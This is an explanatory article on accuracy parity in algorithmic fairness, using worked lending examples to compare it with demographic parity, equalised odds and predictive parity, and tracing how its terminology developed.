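# Accuracy parity: judging fairness by each group's share of correct predictions

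## What accuracy parity requires

Accuracy parity is a fairness criterion for systems that predict something about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a patient has a disease. A system satisfies it when the share of correct predictions is the same in every group, for instance among women and among men. It is one of several criteria known as group fairness criteria. To apply any of them, an auditor computes one statistic for each group and checks whether the results are equal.

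There are many fairness metrics, and whoever builds or audits a system usually chooses among them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act does not specify how to measure bias. Providers, standards bodies and those who interpret non-discrimination law have to settle that among themselves.

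### Outcomes, predictions and groups

The outcome, written Y, is the true answer that the system tries to predict, such as whether an applicant would repay a loan. The prediction, written Ŷ and read "Y-hat", is the system's answer. In many uses the prediction is also the decision, as when a lender grants a loan if the system predicts repayment and refuses it otherwise. The group, G, consists of the people who share a value of a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity, or a combination of values. Combining characteristics can produce many groups. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) tested a system that estimates age from photographs of faces and compared 72 groups formed by crossing age, gender and skin colour.

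When only two answers are possible, one is usually coded as 1 and called positive, and the other is coded as 0 and called negative. For a lender, repayment is the positive outcome, and a positive prediction means a loan. "Positive" does not mean good, and fields differ in which outcome they call positive. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, call a failure on parole the positive outcome because a risk assessment is meant to detect failure. A false positive in their tables is a person wrongly marked as dangerous, while in lending it is a person who gets a loan and does not pay it back.

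A confusion matrix is a table that counts people by outcome and prediction, so two possible outcomes and two possible predictions give four cells. For example, a lender might have 100 applicants in each of two groups, A and B, with 50 in each group who would repay and 50 who would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (would repay, gets the loan) | 50 | 30 |
| False negatives (would repay, refused) | 0 | 20 |
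| False positives (would default, gets the loan) | 20 | 0 |
| True negatives (would default, refused) | 30 | 50 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

The numbers are fictitious. They also suppose that somebody knows what the refused applicants would have done, which a real lender seldom does.

Several rates can be calculated from such a table. The base rate is the share of a group whose outcome is positive, which here is 50% in both groups. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with a positive outcome who get a positive prediction. All 50 applicants in group A who would repay get a loan, so the TPR is 100%; in group B it is 30 out of 50, or 60%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with a negative outcome who get a positive prediction. It is 20 out of 50, or 40%, in group A and zero in group B. The false negative rate is 1 minus the TPR, and the true negative rate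 is 1 minus the FPR.

### The criterion

Group accuracy is the share of a group's members whose prediction is correct. In symbols it is P(Ŷ = Y | G = g), the probability that prediction and outcome agree for a person drawn at random from group g. (The upright bar means "given that".) To compute it, add the true positives to the true negatives and divide by the size of the group. For group A that is (50 + 30)/100, and for group B (30 + 50)/100. Accuracy parity requires that

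P(Ŷ = Y | G = a) = P(Ŷ = Y | G = b)

for every pair of groups a and b. Both of the lender's groups have an accuracy of 80%, so the lender satisfies it.

The same requirement appears in other forms. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, require two groups to have equal error rates, P(Ŷ ≠ Y), which is equivalent to equal accuracy because every prediction is either right or wrong. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, require equal averages of (Ŷ − Y)². When Ŷ and Y are coded 0 or 1, this value is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average over a group is the error rate. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, write a group's accuracy as the ratio of supply (correct predictions) to demand (members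 of the group) and call it the group's well-being.

Accuracy parity also works when there are more than two possible answers. Grazioso and colleagues observe that the formula keeps the same structure, dividing the sum of the diagonal of the group's confusion matrix, where prediction and outcome match, by the size of the group. A lender that sorted applicants into four credit tiers could therefore use the criterion unchanged. A prediction would count as correct only if the tier was exactly right, so placing an applicant one tier too low would count the same as placing them three tiers too low.

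Group accuracies are rarely exactly equal in real data, so in practice people measure the accuracy gap, which is the highest group accuracy minus the lowest, and decide how large a gap they will tolerate. In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) build this tolerance into the system's training by requiring that the error rates of two groups differ by no more than a threshold ε. A smaller ε makes the requirement stricter, and whoever applies it must judge how small ε should be.

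Accuracy parity requires only that accuracy be equal across groups, whatever its level. A system that never errs satisfies it, and a very poor one can too. Zafar and colleagues imagine three classifiers that decide which of three men and three women in the street the police should stop on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon. Two of the men and two of the women are armed. One classifier stops one armed man and the unarmed man and lets the other armed man go. It does the same among the women. It is wrong about two of the three people in each group, but it satisfies accuracy parity because the error rates are equal.

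*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) illustrates the appeal of accuracy parity with a medical diagnostic tool, which one might want to be equally accurate for people of all races or genders. It adds that comparing accuracy alone makes sense when false positives and false negatives are equally bad. They may not be in lending, where an applicant wrongly refused a loan is in a quite different position from one wrongly accepted.

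### Four other criteria

Discussions of accuracy parity constantly refer to four other members of the family.

- Demographic parity requires equal shares of positive predictions in all groups, P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b), so that the lender would grant loans to the same proportion of applicants in A and in B.
- Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, requires equal true positive rates, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b), so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to.
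- Equalised odds, from the same work, requires equal true positive rates and also equal false positive rates, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = b).
- Predictive parity requires equal shares of correct predictions among those predicted positive, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b), so that a granted loan is as likely to come back from one group as from the other.

### Where the criterion and its names came from

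Much of this vocabulary dates from a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* recounts that the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not rearrested, black defendants were twice as likely to have been misclassified as high risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, defended the tool in a report by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, which argued among other things that COMPAS had "accuracy equity".

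That phrase sounds like accuracy parity but means something else. Berk and colleagues explain in a footnote that the Northpointe report compared the area under the curve, or AUC, for black and white defendants. The AUC measures how well a tool ranks people by risk. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who does not. It involves no cut-off between "high risk" and "low risk", so a tool could rank people equally well in two groups and still classify a larger share of one group correctly once someone sets a cut-off.

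Zafar and colleagues set out the requirement as equal error rates in an October 2016 paper. They wanted a test for cases where the true outcomes are on record, so that one can check whether a decision was right as well as who received it. They called a violation "disparate mistreatment" and offered five ways to measure it. The first was the overall misclassification rate, which is equal across groups under accuracy parity. The other four count errors only among people with a given outcome or a given prediction. They held that the choice of measure depends on the application. For pre-trial detention, they suggested that equal false positive rates might be enough, reasoning that jailing an innocent person is worse than releasing a guilty one.

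In May 2017, Berk and colleagues included "overall accuracy equality" as the first of six definitions of fairness for criminal justice, citing a 2016 work by Berk for it. They noted that the definition is not in common use, because it does not distinguish accuracy for successes from accuracy for failures.

The term "accuracy parity" was in print by 2018. Heidari and colleagues use it in a table, but in their text they call it "equality of accuracy" and credit the idea to Buolamwini and Gebru, whose study of commercial systems for classifying gender from photographs found the most errors for darker-skinned women. Several papers used the name in 2019, each with its own account of where the idea came from. Zhao and colleagues trace it to Zafar's group. In *The invisible power of fairness. How machine learning shapes democracy*, Beretta, Santangelo and colleagues (2019) give the standard formula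 but cite the Northpointe report for it, although Berk reads that report as having measured the AUC. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov present accuracy parity as a weaker form of equalised odds.

The last of these papers also gives a practical reason for the criterion's appeal, which is that accuracy can be measured whatever the task. Its experiments included identifying species in nature photographs and predicting the next word of a Reddit post. In such tasks no answer is more advantageous to receive than another, so a criterion like equal opportunity, which singles out a favourable outcome, cannot be applied.

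The name of a measure is still not a reliable guide to its formula. Grazioso and colleagues treat "equal accuracy", "accuracy parity" and "overall accuracy equality" as synonyms, and *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) also uses the last of these for similar accuracy across groups. But Grazioso and colleagues found that a paper by Purificato and colleagues uses "overall accuracy equality" for a different formula, which calculates the share of correct predictions separately for each possible answer and adds the shares. For group A of the lender's applicants, this gives 50/70 for the loans granted plus 30/30 for the refusals, or about 1.71, which cannot be a share of correct predictions because it exceeds 1.

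The term has also taken on a different meaning in privacy research. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) uses what it calls a version of accuracy parity to study systems whose training limits how much they can reveal about any individual in the data. It looks at how much accuracy each group loses to the privacy technique. A model has parity "for" a single group if it minimizes that group's loss, so the term no longer describes a comparison between two groups' accuracies.

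Related terms also vary in meaning. "Disparate mistreatment" covers five error rates in the original paper, but *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) equates it with "error parity" and uses both only for errors among people with the same true outcome. "Predictive equality" means equal false positive rates in *Algorithmic Fairness*, but in *Maximal Fairness* (2023) it means that a negative prediction is equally likely to be correct in every group. Equalised odds is also called "error rate balance", "separation" and "positive rate parity". Even "accuracy" is sometimes used loosely. Hardt and colleagues write that equalised odds makes accuracy equally high in all groups, but their definition equalises the true and false positive rates. Papers on the same subject can also code outcomes in opposite ways. Beretta and colleagues discuss the same kind of risk assessment as Berk's group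 but code low risk as positive, so a false positive in one paper is a false negative in the other.

The formula is a better guide to a fairness criterion than its name, because the terms to the right of the conditioning bar show which people are being compared. Accuracy parity has only the group there. Equal opportunity and equalised odds add the outcome Y, so they compare people who share a true outcome. Predictive parity instead adds the prediction Ŷ, so it compares people who received the same prediction.

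## Writing group accuracy as supply over demand

Group accuracy is a conditional probability, and every conditional probability is one quantity divided by another. Xu and colleagues use this to write several fairness criteria as supply divided by demand. They track supply and demand separately because they study decisions that a system repeats over time, where each quantity has its own running total. Separating them is also useful for a single set of predictions, because it shows exactly where two criteria differ.

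### From a probability to two counts

The probability of one thing given another is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the second. For group accuracy, that gives

P(Ŷ = Y | G = g) = P(Ŷ = Y, G = g) / P(G = g).

The comma stands for "and". The numerator is the share of the population that belongs to group g and has a correct prediction, and the denominator is the share that belongs to group g. The lender in the running example has 200 applicants. Group A has 100 of them, or 50%, and 80 of those 100 have a correct prediction, which is 40% of all applicants. Dividing 0.4 by 0.5 gives an accuracy of 0.8 for group A.

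An auditor normally has a sample instead of the true probabilities. If the sample contains n people, D_g of them belong to group g, and S_g of those have a correct prediction, then S_g/n and D_g/n estimate the two probabilities. Dividing the first by the second cancels n and leaves S_g/D_g, or 80/100 for group A. A group's estimated accuracy therefore does not depend on how many people from other groups are in the sample. An auditor can collect extra cases from a small group without distorting its accuracy, as long as they are a random draw from that group.

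### The same form for other criteria

Other criteria need different counts. The table applies the definitions of Xu and colleagues to the lender's applicants.

| Criterion | Supply | Demand | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy parity | Members with a correct prediction | All members | 80/100 | 80/100 |
| Demographic parity | Members who get a loan | All members | 70/100 | 30/100 |
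| Equal opportunity | Members who would repay and get a loan | Members who would repay | 50/50 | 30/50 |
| Equalised odds, true positive rate | Members who would repay and get a loan | Members who would repay | 50/50 | 30/50 |
| Equalised odds, false positive rate | Members who would default and get a loan | Members who would default | 20/50 | 0/50 |

Accuracy parity and demographic parity have the same demand, so they differ only in supply. Both count applicants who would repay and get a loan, and neither counts those who would repay but are refused. Among applicants who would default, demographic parity counts those who get a loan (20 in group A and none in group B), while accuracy parity counts those the lender refuses (30 in group A and 50 in group B). As a result, the groups differ by 40 percentage points under demographic parity but are equal under accuracy parity.

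Equalised odds needs two pairs of counts, one for the true positive rate and one for the false positive rate. For the false positive rate, "well-being" is not always a suitable name for the ratio. In lending, a higher false positive rate means more loans for people who will default, which one might regard as a benefit to them. In the parole setting of Berk and colleagues, it means more people wrongly marked as dangerous. The test for equality works in both settings, but the group with the higher ratio is not always better off.

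Predictive parity also fits this form, though Xu and colleagues do not list it. The demand is the people who got a loan, and the supply is those among them who repay, so the ratios are 50/70 and 30/30. Here the lender's decisions determine who is in the demand.

Xu and colleagues list accuracy parity among the criteria that fit their scheme, but none of their three main simulations uses it. In their survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), Gohar, Tang and colleagues likewise explain supply and demand through equal opportunity, with qualified applicants as the demand. In Xu and colleagues' original paper, the lending example mistakenly swaps the symbols for supply and demand, and the appendix wrongly credits equal opportunity and equalised odds to Dwork and colleagues instead of Hardt and colleagues. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork and colleagues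 define demographic parity, which they call "statistical parity", and argue that it is insufficient.

### Who has a claim, and what satisfies it

Choosing a demand and a supply means deciding who has a claim on the system and what satisfies that claim. Xu and colleagues leave both choices to the user. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, interpret such choices in moral terms. They analyse a fairness criterion partly by how much each combination of decision and outcome benefits or harms the person. They also look for a "claim differentiator", a feature that separates people with different moral claims to the benefit.

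Under equal opportunity, the true outcome is the claim differentiator. Only applicants who would repay have a claim, and a loan satisfies it. Baumann and colleagues point out that a lender who adopts this criterion assumes that a loan is worth the same to everyone who would repay, and that what happens to people who would default is irrelevant. They consider both assumptions open to dispute, since a loan can harm a borrower who cannot repay it.

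Demographic parity has no claim differentiator, so every applicant has an equal claim, and a loan satisfies that claim whether or not the applicant can repay. *Fairness Through Awareness* describes how an organisation could exploit this. The organisation might deliberately choose unqualified members of a group, which would meet the requirement because the supply is the same as if it had chosen the best candidates. It could later cite their failures as grounds for discriminating against the group.

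Accuracy parity also gives every member a claim, but to a correct prediction, even an unfavorable one. The 30 applicants in group A who would default and whom the lender refuses count as satisfied. The 20 who would default but get a loan count as unsatisfied, although they received what they applied for.

Baumann and colleagues make the assumption precise by writing the benefit to a person as a weight w with two subscripts, the decision first and the outcome second, so that w₁₀ is the value of a loan to someone who defaults. Their tables of standard criteria have no row for accuracy parity, but setting w₁₁ = w₀₀ = 1 and w₁₀ = w₀₁ = 0 reproduces it, because the average benefit in a group is then the group's accuracy. They also show that adding a constant to all four weights, or multiplying all four by the same factor, leaves the criterion unchanged. The weights therefore don't have to be 1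 and 0, but w₁₁ must equal w₀₀ and w₁₀ must equal w₀₁. Read as a requirement of equal benefit, accuracy parity thus treats a correct refusal as worth as much to the applicant as a correctly granted loan. Few applicants would agree, which is one reason to question whether the ratio measures well-being.

### Supply and demand without a market

Economists use "supply" and "demand" differently. *Supply and Demand*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund (Asmundson, 2019), describes supply as the quantities suppliers are willing to produce at each price, and demand as the quantities consumers are willing to buy at each price. Each is a curve, and the two meet at the market-clearing price. In a fairness ratio, each is a single count and there is no price, so nothing in the ratio closes the shortfall if a lender refuses many creditworthy applicants.

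Economic demand also depends on what people want and can afford. CUNY's textbook chapter *Demand and Supply and Market Equilibrium* explains that someone who cannot pay for a good has no effective demand for it. In a fairness ratio, people count toward demand because of a fact about them, such as their group or true outcome, regardless of what they want.

In every row of the table, the supply is part of the demand, so the ratio is a share and cannot exceed 1. Xu and colleagues depart from this in a simulation of an epidemic in a social network, where they divide the vaccinations given to a group by the group's new infections. The people vaccinated need not be the people infected, so a group with 30 vaccinations and 20 new infections would score 1.5. This score measures effort relative to need, not the share of people served.

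### Dividing a resource by need

The fairness ratio is more closely related to older work on dividing a limited resource. *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues, 2018) studies an allocator that divides a fixed number of units, such as police officers or loans, among groups. Some members of each group are candidates, the people the allocator wants the resource to reach. A group's discovery probability is the expected share of its candidates who receive a unit, and an allocation is fair if this probability is approximately equal in all groups. Xu and colleagues call this requirement equality of discovery probability and treat it as a special case of equal opportunity, with candidates as the people whose outcome is positive.

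Which allocation meets the requirement depends on how well the allocator can find candidates within a group. Elzayn and colleagues analyse two extremes. In their random model, units go to members of a group whether or not they are candidates, so a candidate's chance of receiving one is the number of units divided by the size of the group. In their precision model, units go only to candidates, so the chance is the number of units divided by the number of candidates, up to a maximum of 1. For example, suppose two districts of 1,000 people each share 60 units, and the first has 50 candidates while the second has 100. Under the random model, a fair allocation sends 30 units to each district, giving every candidate a 3% chance. Under the precision model, it sends 20 to the first and 40 to the second, giving every candidate a 40% chance.

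Elzayn and colleagues state that their definition does not depend on whether people want the resource. In their policing example, the candidates are people who have committed a crime, and the resource leads to their arrest. In another example, the candidates are programmers who might see a job advertisement. This sets a precedent for accuracy parity, which counts a correct prediction even when it is unwelcome. The important difference is that police officers are scarce, so an officer sent to one district is unavailable to another, whereas a correct prediction about one person does not prevent a correct prediction about anyone else.

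In *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2019) derive a ratio even closer to that of Xu and colleagues. They imagine two villages that share two generators, each able to power one house, and a committee that must place them before it knows where storms will strike. Each week, the first village has a 40% chance that two houses lose power, and the second has a 70% chance that three do; otherwise, none do. The expected need is therefore 0.8 houses in the first village and 2.1 in the second. With one generator each, the villages serve an average of 0.4 and 0.7 houses a week, so a house in need has a 50% chance of getting power in the first village and a 33% chance in the second. Sending both generators to the second village would serve more houses, 1.4 a week on average instead of 1.1, but would leave the first village with none.

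Donahue and Kleinberg's ratio divides expected service by expected need. Elzayn and colleagues instead calculate the share served in each period and then average the shares, and the two methods can give quite different answers. Suppose a village has one generator, which can power one house at a time. One house needs it in half of all weeks, and four houses need it in the other half. The weekly shares are 100% and 25%, which average 62.5%. But over two typical weeks, five houses need power and two get it, which is 40%. Donahue and Kleinberg prefer their ratio because it gives the chance that an individual house in need will get power. Xu and colleagues also total supply and demand over time before dividing.

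The more recent *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) redefines demand for cases where capacity is tight and the system knows much less about one group than another. In these cases, equal opportunity can direct most of the resource to the group whose deserving members are hardest to identify. The paper's alternative, achievable equal opportunity, counts as demand only the people with a positive outcome whom the system could have reached by giving their group all the available capacity.

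Suppose a school programme has 12 places, and two groups contain 100 gifted children each. The selection system is always right about the first group, but only one in three of the children it picks from the second is gifted. Equal opportunity requires 3 places for the first group and 9 for the second, which reaches 3 gifted children in each. If one group received all 12 places, the system would reach 12 gifted children in the first group or 4 in the second, and these numbers are the groups' achievable demand. Meeting the same share of achievable demand in each group means giving each 6 places, which reaches 6 out of 12 and 2 out of 4. The programme then has 8 gifted children instead of 6. Whether this is fairer is debatable, since the second group's achievable demand is smaller only because the system is bad at recognising gifted children in that group.

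### Measuring the bias

Whatever the supply and demand, Xu and colleagues define the bias as the largest ratio minus the smallest:

b = max(S_g/D_g) − min(S_g/D_g).

For accuracy parity, this is the accuracy gap. The lender's bias is 0 by that criterion and 0.4 by both demographic parity and equal opportunity. Equalised odds has two biases, one for each pair of counts, and both are 0.4 here.

The allocation literature had already used the same measure, worded differently. Elzayn and colleagues require every pair of groups to differ by no more than a tolerance α. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) reports that D'Amour and colleagues measured fairness by the maximum pairwise disparity in discovery probabilities. These measures agree because the largest difference between any two groups is always the difference between the highest and the lowest.

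One could divide the ratios instead of subtracting them. Hardt and colleagues describe a test for demographic parity that does this, and its proponents link the test to an "80% rule" in the legal literature. The lender's figures of 30% and 70% give about 0.43, far below 0.8. Division can make a small gap look large or a large gap look small. Accuracies of 98% and 96% differ by 2 points and have a ratio of 0.98, but the second group has twice the error rate.

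With more than two groups, the bias depends only on the two extremes. If three groups have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, the bias is 0.3, and it stays at 0.3 if the middle group rises to 90%. Xu and colleagues found this inconvenient for training a system, because an algorithm that reduces b step by step adjusts only the top and bottom groups and neglects others close behind them. They therefore train with a smoothed version,

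b_soft = (1/β) log Σ exp(β S_g/D_g) + (1/β) log Σ exp(−β S_g/D_g),

where each sum runs over all groups and β controls the smoothing. This value is never below b and never more than (2 log M)/β above it, where M is the number of groups. With β = 20, a setting from their experiments, it is about 0.307 for the three groups above and rises to about 0.335 when the middle group moves up to 90%. The increase reflects the fact that two groups are now far ahead of the third.

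### The level of demand

Dividing by demand removes information about its size. A group of 10 with 8 correct predictions and a group of 10,000 with 8,000 have the same accuracy, though the system is wrong about 2 people in one and 2,000 in the other. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their measure but consider it minor for a single set of decisions, because the decision-maker usually can't control demand. Over a longer period, decisions can change demand. One might want it to stay low when it consists of infected people and high when it consists of qualified applicants.

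A group's ratio can therefore improve because demand shrinks. Under equal opportunity, group B's ratio is 30/50, because the lender refuses 20 applicants who would have repaid. If the refusals damaged those applicants' finances so much that they could no longer repay a loan, the ratio would become 30/30, and group B would match group A without receiving any more loans. Xu and colleagues propose adding a term to the training objective that rewards greater demand in the disadvantaged group. They did not need the term in their own lending simulation, where methods that took fairness into account only mildly reduced the number of qualified applicants in that group.

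Accuracy parity is less susceptible to this effect because its demand is the size of the group, which changes only when people join or leave. But its supply depends on outcomes. If the same 20 applicants lost the ability to repay but still applied, the lender's refusals would become correct, and group B's accuracy would rise from 80/100 to 100/100.

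## How accuracy parity compares with demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity

The two groups in the running example have the same base rate, 50%, but most conflicts between fairness criteria appear only when base rates differ. Suppose the lender also has 100 applicants in group C, of whom 50 would repay, and 100 in group D, of whom 20 would, so their base rates are 50% and 20%.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

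A group contains people with a positive outcome, whose share is the base rate p_g, and people with a negative outcome, whose share is 1 − p_g. The system is right about a fraction TPR_g of those who would repay and a fraction TNR_g of those who would default. Group accuracy is therefore

accuracy_g = p_g × TPR_g + (1 − p_g) × TNR_g.

For group A of the running example, this gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and for group B, 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. The two rates are swapped between the groups, but the averages are equal because the base rate is 0.5 in both.

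The TPR and TNR describe how the system performs, but their weights depend on the base rate, which is a fact about the population. A lender that refuses everyone has a TPR of 0 and a TNR of 1 in every group, so its accuracy is 1 − p_g, which is 50% in group C and 80% in group D. It treats every applicant identically but has an accuracy gap of 30 percentage points. A lender that approves everyone also has a 30-point gap, but in the other direction, with accuracy of 50% in group C and 20% in group D. A lender that tosses a coin for each applicant is right half the time in both groups, so it satisfies accuracy parity.

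The same effect appears in real data. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) used the Adult dataset, a standard collection of records from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, as 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women do. An ordinary neural network, trained without regard to fairness, had error rates that work out at about 19.5% for men and 8.0% for women. Although the network was much more accurate for women, it improved less for them on the simple rule of predicting a low income for everyone. That rule would be wrong for 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women, so the network reduced the error rate by more than 11 percentage points for men and about 3 for women.

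### Equalised odds

Under equalised odds the TPR and TNR are the same in every group, so only the base rates can make accuracies differ. Subtracting one group's accuracy from another's leaves

accuracy_a − accuracy_b = (p_a − p_b) × (TPR − TNR).

Zhao and colleagues derive the same result in terms of errors, showing that the accuracy gap is the difference in base rates times the difference between the false positive rate and the false negative rate.

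Suppose the lender has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 in both groups, so its TNR is 0.7. In group C it is right about 45 of the 50 applicants who would repay and 35 of the 50 who would default, an accuracy of 80%. In group D it is right about 18 of the 20 who would repay and 56 of the 80 who would default, an accuracy of 74%. The gap of 6 points is the difference in repayment rates (0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3) multiplied by the difference between the TPR and the TNR (0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2). Accuracy is lower in group D because more of its applicants would default, and the lender is worse at recognising them than people who would repay.

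Equalised odds therefore implies accuracy parity only if the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the TNR. Researchers often treat accuracy parity as the weaker of the two criteria. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov present it that way, and Grazioso and colleagues call equalised odds "strictly stronger" than equal accuracy. That is right for groups with equal base rates. Equalised odds imposes more equations than accuracy parity, but when base rates differ, a system can satisfy all of them and still have an accuracy gap.

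Accuracy parity does not guarantee equalised odds, even when base rates are equal. Groups A and B have the same accuracy, but their true positive rates differ by 40 percentage points, as do their false positive rates.

A system can meet both accuracy parity and equalised odds. A perfect one does, and so does any system whose TPR and TNR are both, say, 0.8 in every group, since a weighted average of 0.8 and 0.8 is 0.8 whatever the weights. But the lender then can't choose which kind of error to avoid more. If a default costs much more than a repaid loan earns, the lender will want a TNR well above its TPR. With unequal base rates, that difference makes accuracy vary between groups, even if each rate is the same in every group.

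Real systems satisfy equalised odds only approximately. For those, Zhao and colleagues prove that the accuracy gap is at most

|p_a − p_b| × (FPR + FNR) + 2 × (equalised odds gap),

where FPR and FNR are the rates for everyone together, and the equalised odds gap is the larger of the differences in TPR and FPR between the groups. For groups C and D the limit is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.12, twice the actual gap, so it is a loose one. Its use is to suggest a method. A developer who equalises the odds and also pushes down the sum of the two error rates will squeeze the accuracy gap too.

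Zhao's group built a training procedure, CFAIR, on this idea. A neural network turns each person's data into an internal representation, and two other networks, called adversaries, are trained alongside it to predict the person's group from that representation. One adversary is trained only on people with a positive outcome and the other only on people with a negative outcome. If neither can distinguish the groups, any decision based on the representation satisfies equalised odds. CFAIR also replaces the usual training objective, which counts all errors alike, with one that gives the two outcomes equal weight, however rare one of them is.

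The comparison on the Adult data shows that equalised odds can do little for accuracy parity on its own. LAFTR and a variant of CFAIR without the reweighted objective both achieved a small equalised odds gap but kept an accuracy gap of about 12 points between men and women. With base rates 19.6 points apart, a 12-point accuracy gap would require false positive and false negative rates about 60 points apart if equalised odds held exactly. CFAIR at its strongest setting reduced the accuracy gap almost to zero, but it made more errors overall, because only a quarter of the people in the dataset have high incomes and the reweighted objective gives them disproportionate weight. On the COMPAS data, where 40.0% of white and 52.9% of black defendants reoffended, the outcomes are more evenly balanced, and CFAIR lost less accuracy than the other fairness methods did.

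### Demographic parity

Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group C would repay a loan, and 20 of 100 in group D. A lender who could foresee every outcome would approve only those applicants. It would be 100% accurate in both groups, but its approval rates would differ by 30 percentage points, which violates demographic parity. To equalise the rates, it would have to knowingly reject some applicants who would repay or approve some who would default.

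The minimum number of mistakes follows from a short proof by Zhao and Gordon. Write s_g for the share of group g that gets a positive prediction. This share exceeds the base rate by the false positives and falls short of it by the false negatives, so s_g − p_g is the group's share of false positives minus its share of false negatives. The error rate is the sum of those two shares, and a sum of two non-negative numbers is never smaller than their difference. Hence

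|s_g − p_g| ≤ error_g.

Under demographic parity both groups have the same share s. The distance between the two base rates cannot exceed the distance from p_a to s plus the distance from s to p_b, which gives

|p_a − p_b| ≤ |p_a − s| + |s − p_b| ≤ error_a + error_b.

The error rates for groups C and D must add up to at least 30%, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more. Better data or algorithms cannot lower these limits, because the proof holds however the system makes its predictions.

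The bound leaves open how the groups share the errors. A lender with perfect foresight could choose any of these:

| Share of each group that gets a loan | Accuracy in group C | Accuracy in group D |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 100% |
| 35% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | 100% | 70% |

Only the middle row also satisfies accuracy parity. If the two groups' error rates are equal and sum to at least |p_a − p_b|, each is at least half that difference, so accuracy cannot exceed 1 − |p_a − p_b|/2, or 85% here. The lender makes opposite mistakes in the two groups, refusing 15 people in group C who would have repaid and lending to 15 people in group D who will default.

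The middle row's effect on overall accuracy depends on the sizes of the groups. With 100 applicants in each, overall accuracy is 85% in every row, so a lender already committed to demographic parity loses no overall accuracy by adding accuracy parity. If group D made up only a tenth of all applicants, the lender could approve half of each group, make no mistakes in group C and be wrong about 3% of applicants overall. Adding accuracy parity would raise that error rate to 15%. Zhao and Gordon point out the opposite danger, that overall error can look small while a minority group bears nearly all of it.

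If the lender relaxes demographic parity and allows the shares to differ by up to δ, the lower bound on the sum of the error rates falls by δ, to |p_a − p_b| − δ. With a tolerance of 10 points, the ceiling on accuracy for groups C and D rises from 85% to 90%.

Zhao and Gordon also trained their income predictor against an adversary trained to predict a person's sex from the network's internal representation. As they raised the weight on defeating the adversary, the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes fell from 18.9 points to 2.8, while the sum of the error rates for men and women rose from 27.5% to 36.0%. The accuracy gap changed little. It fell from 11.5 points to 10.6, then rose to 11.2, although Zhao and Gordon describe it as "gradually decreasing".

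There is also a proof that a representation that hides group membership can bring accuracy parity with it. The accuracy gap cannot exceed the sum of three quantities: the errors that even the best possible predictor would make in the two groups, the difference between the groups' feature distributions, and the disagreement between the best predictors for each group. Adversarial training can remove the difference in feature distributions. But by much the same argument, the sum is also an upper limit on the difference in base rates. It can therefore be small only when base rates are nearly equal, when demographic parity hardly conflicts with accuracy anyway.

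When two groups have exactly equal base rates, a classifier that satisfies both demographic parity and accuracy parity also satisfies every other criterion defined on the confusion matrix. Demographic parity gives both groups the same share of positive predictions, so the share of false positives minus the share of false negatives is the same in each group. Accuracy parity makes the sum of those two shares the same as well. Each kind of error is therefore equally common in both groups, and their confusion matrices, expressed as shares of each group, are identical.

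### Predictive parity

Accuracy is also an average over predictions. Call the share of positive predictions that are correct the positive predictive value, or PPV, and the share of negative predictions that are correct the negative predictive value, or NPV. Then

accuracy_g = s_g × PPV_g + (1 − s_g) × NPV_g.

The share of people who get a positive prediction now does the work that the base rate did before.

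Predictive parity requires equal PPVs but not equal NPVs, so it constrains only part of this average. Groups A and B have equal accuracy but unequal PPVs. The reverse is also possible. Suppose the lender approves 40 of 100 applicants in group C, of whom 30 repay, and 20 of 100 in group D, of whom 15 repay. The PPV is 75% in both groups, so predictive parity holds. But the lender also refuses 20 people in group C who would have repaid, and only 5 in group D, so its accuracy is 70% for group C and 90% for group D.

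If the NPVs are equal as well, the accuracy gap takes a familiar form:

accuracy_a − accuracy_b = (s_a − s_b) × (PPV − NPV).

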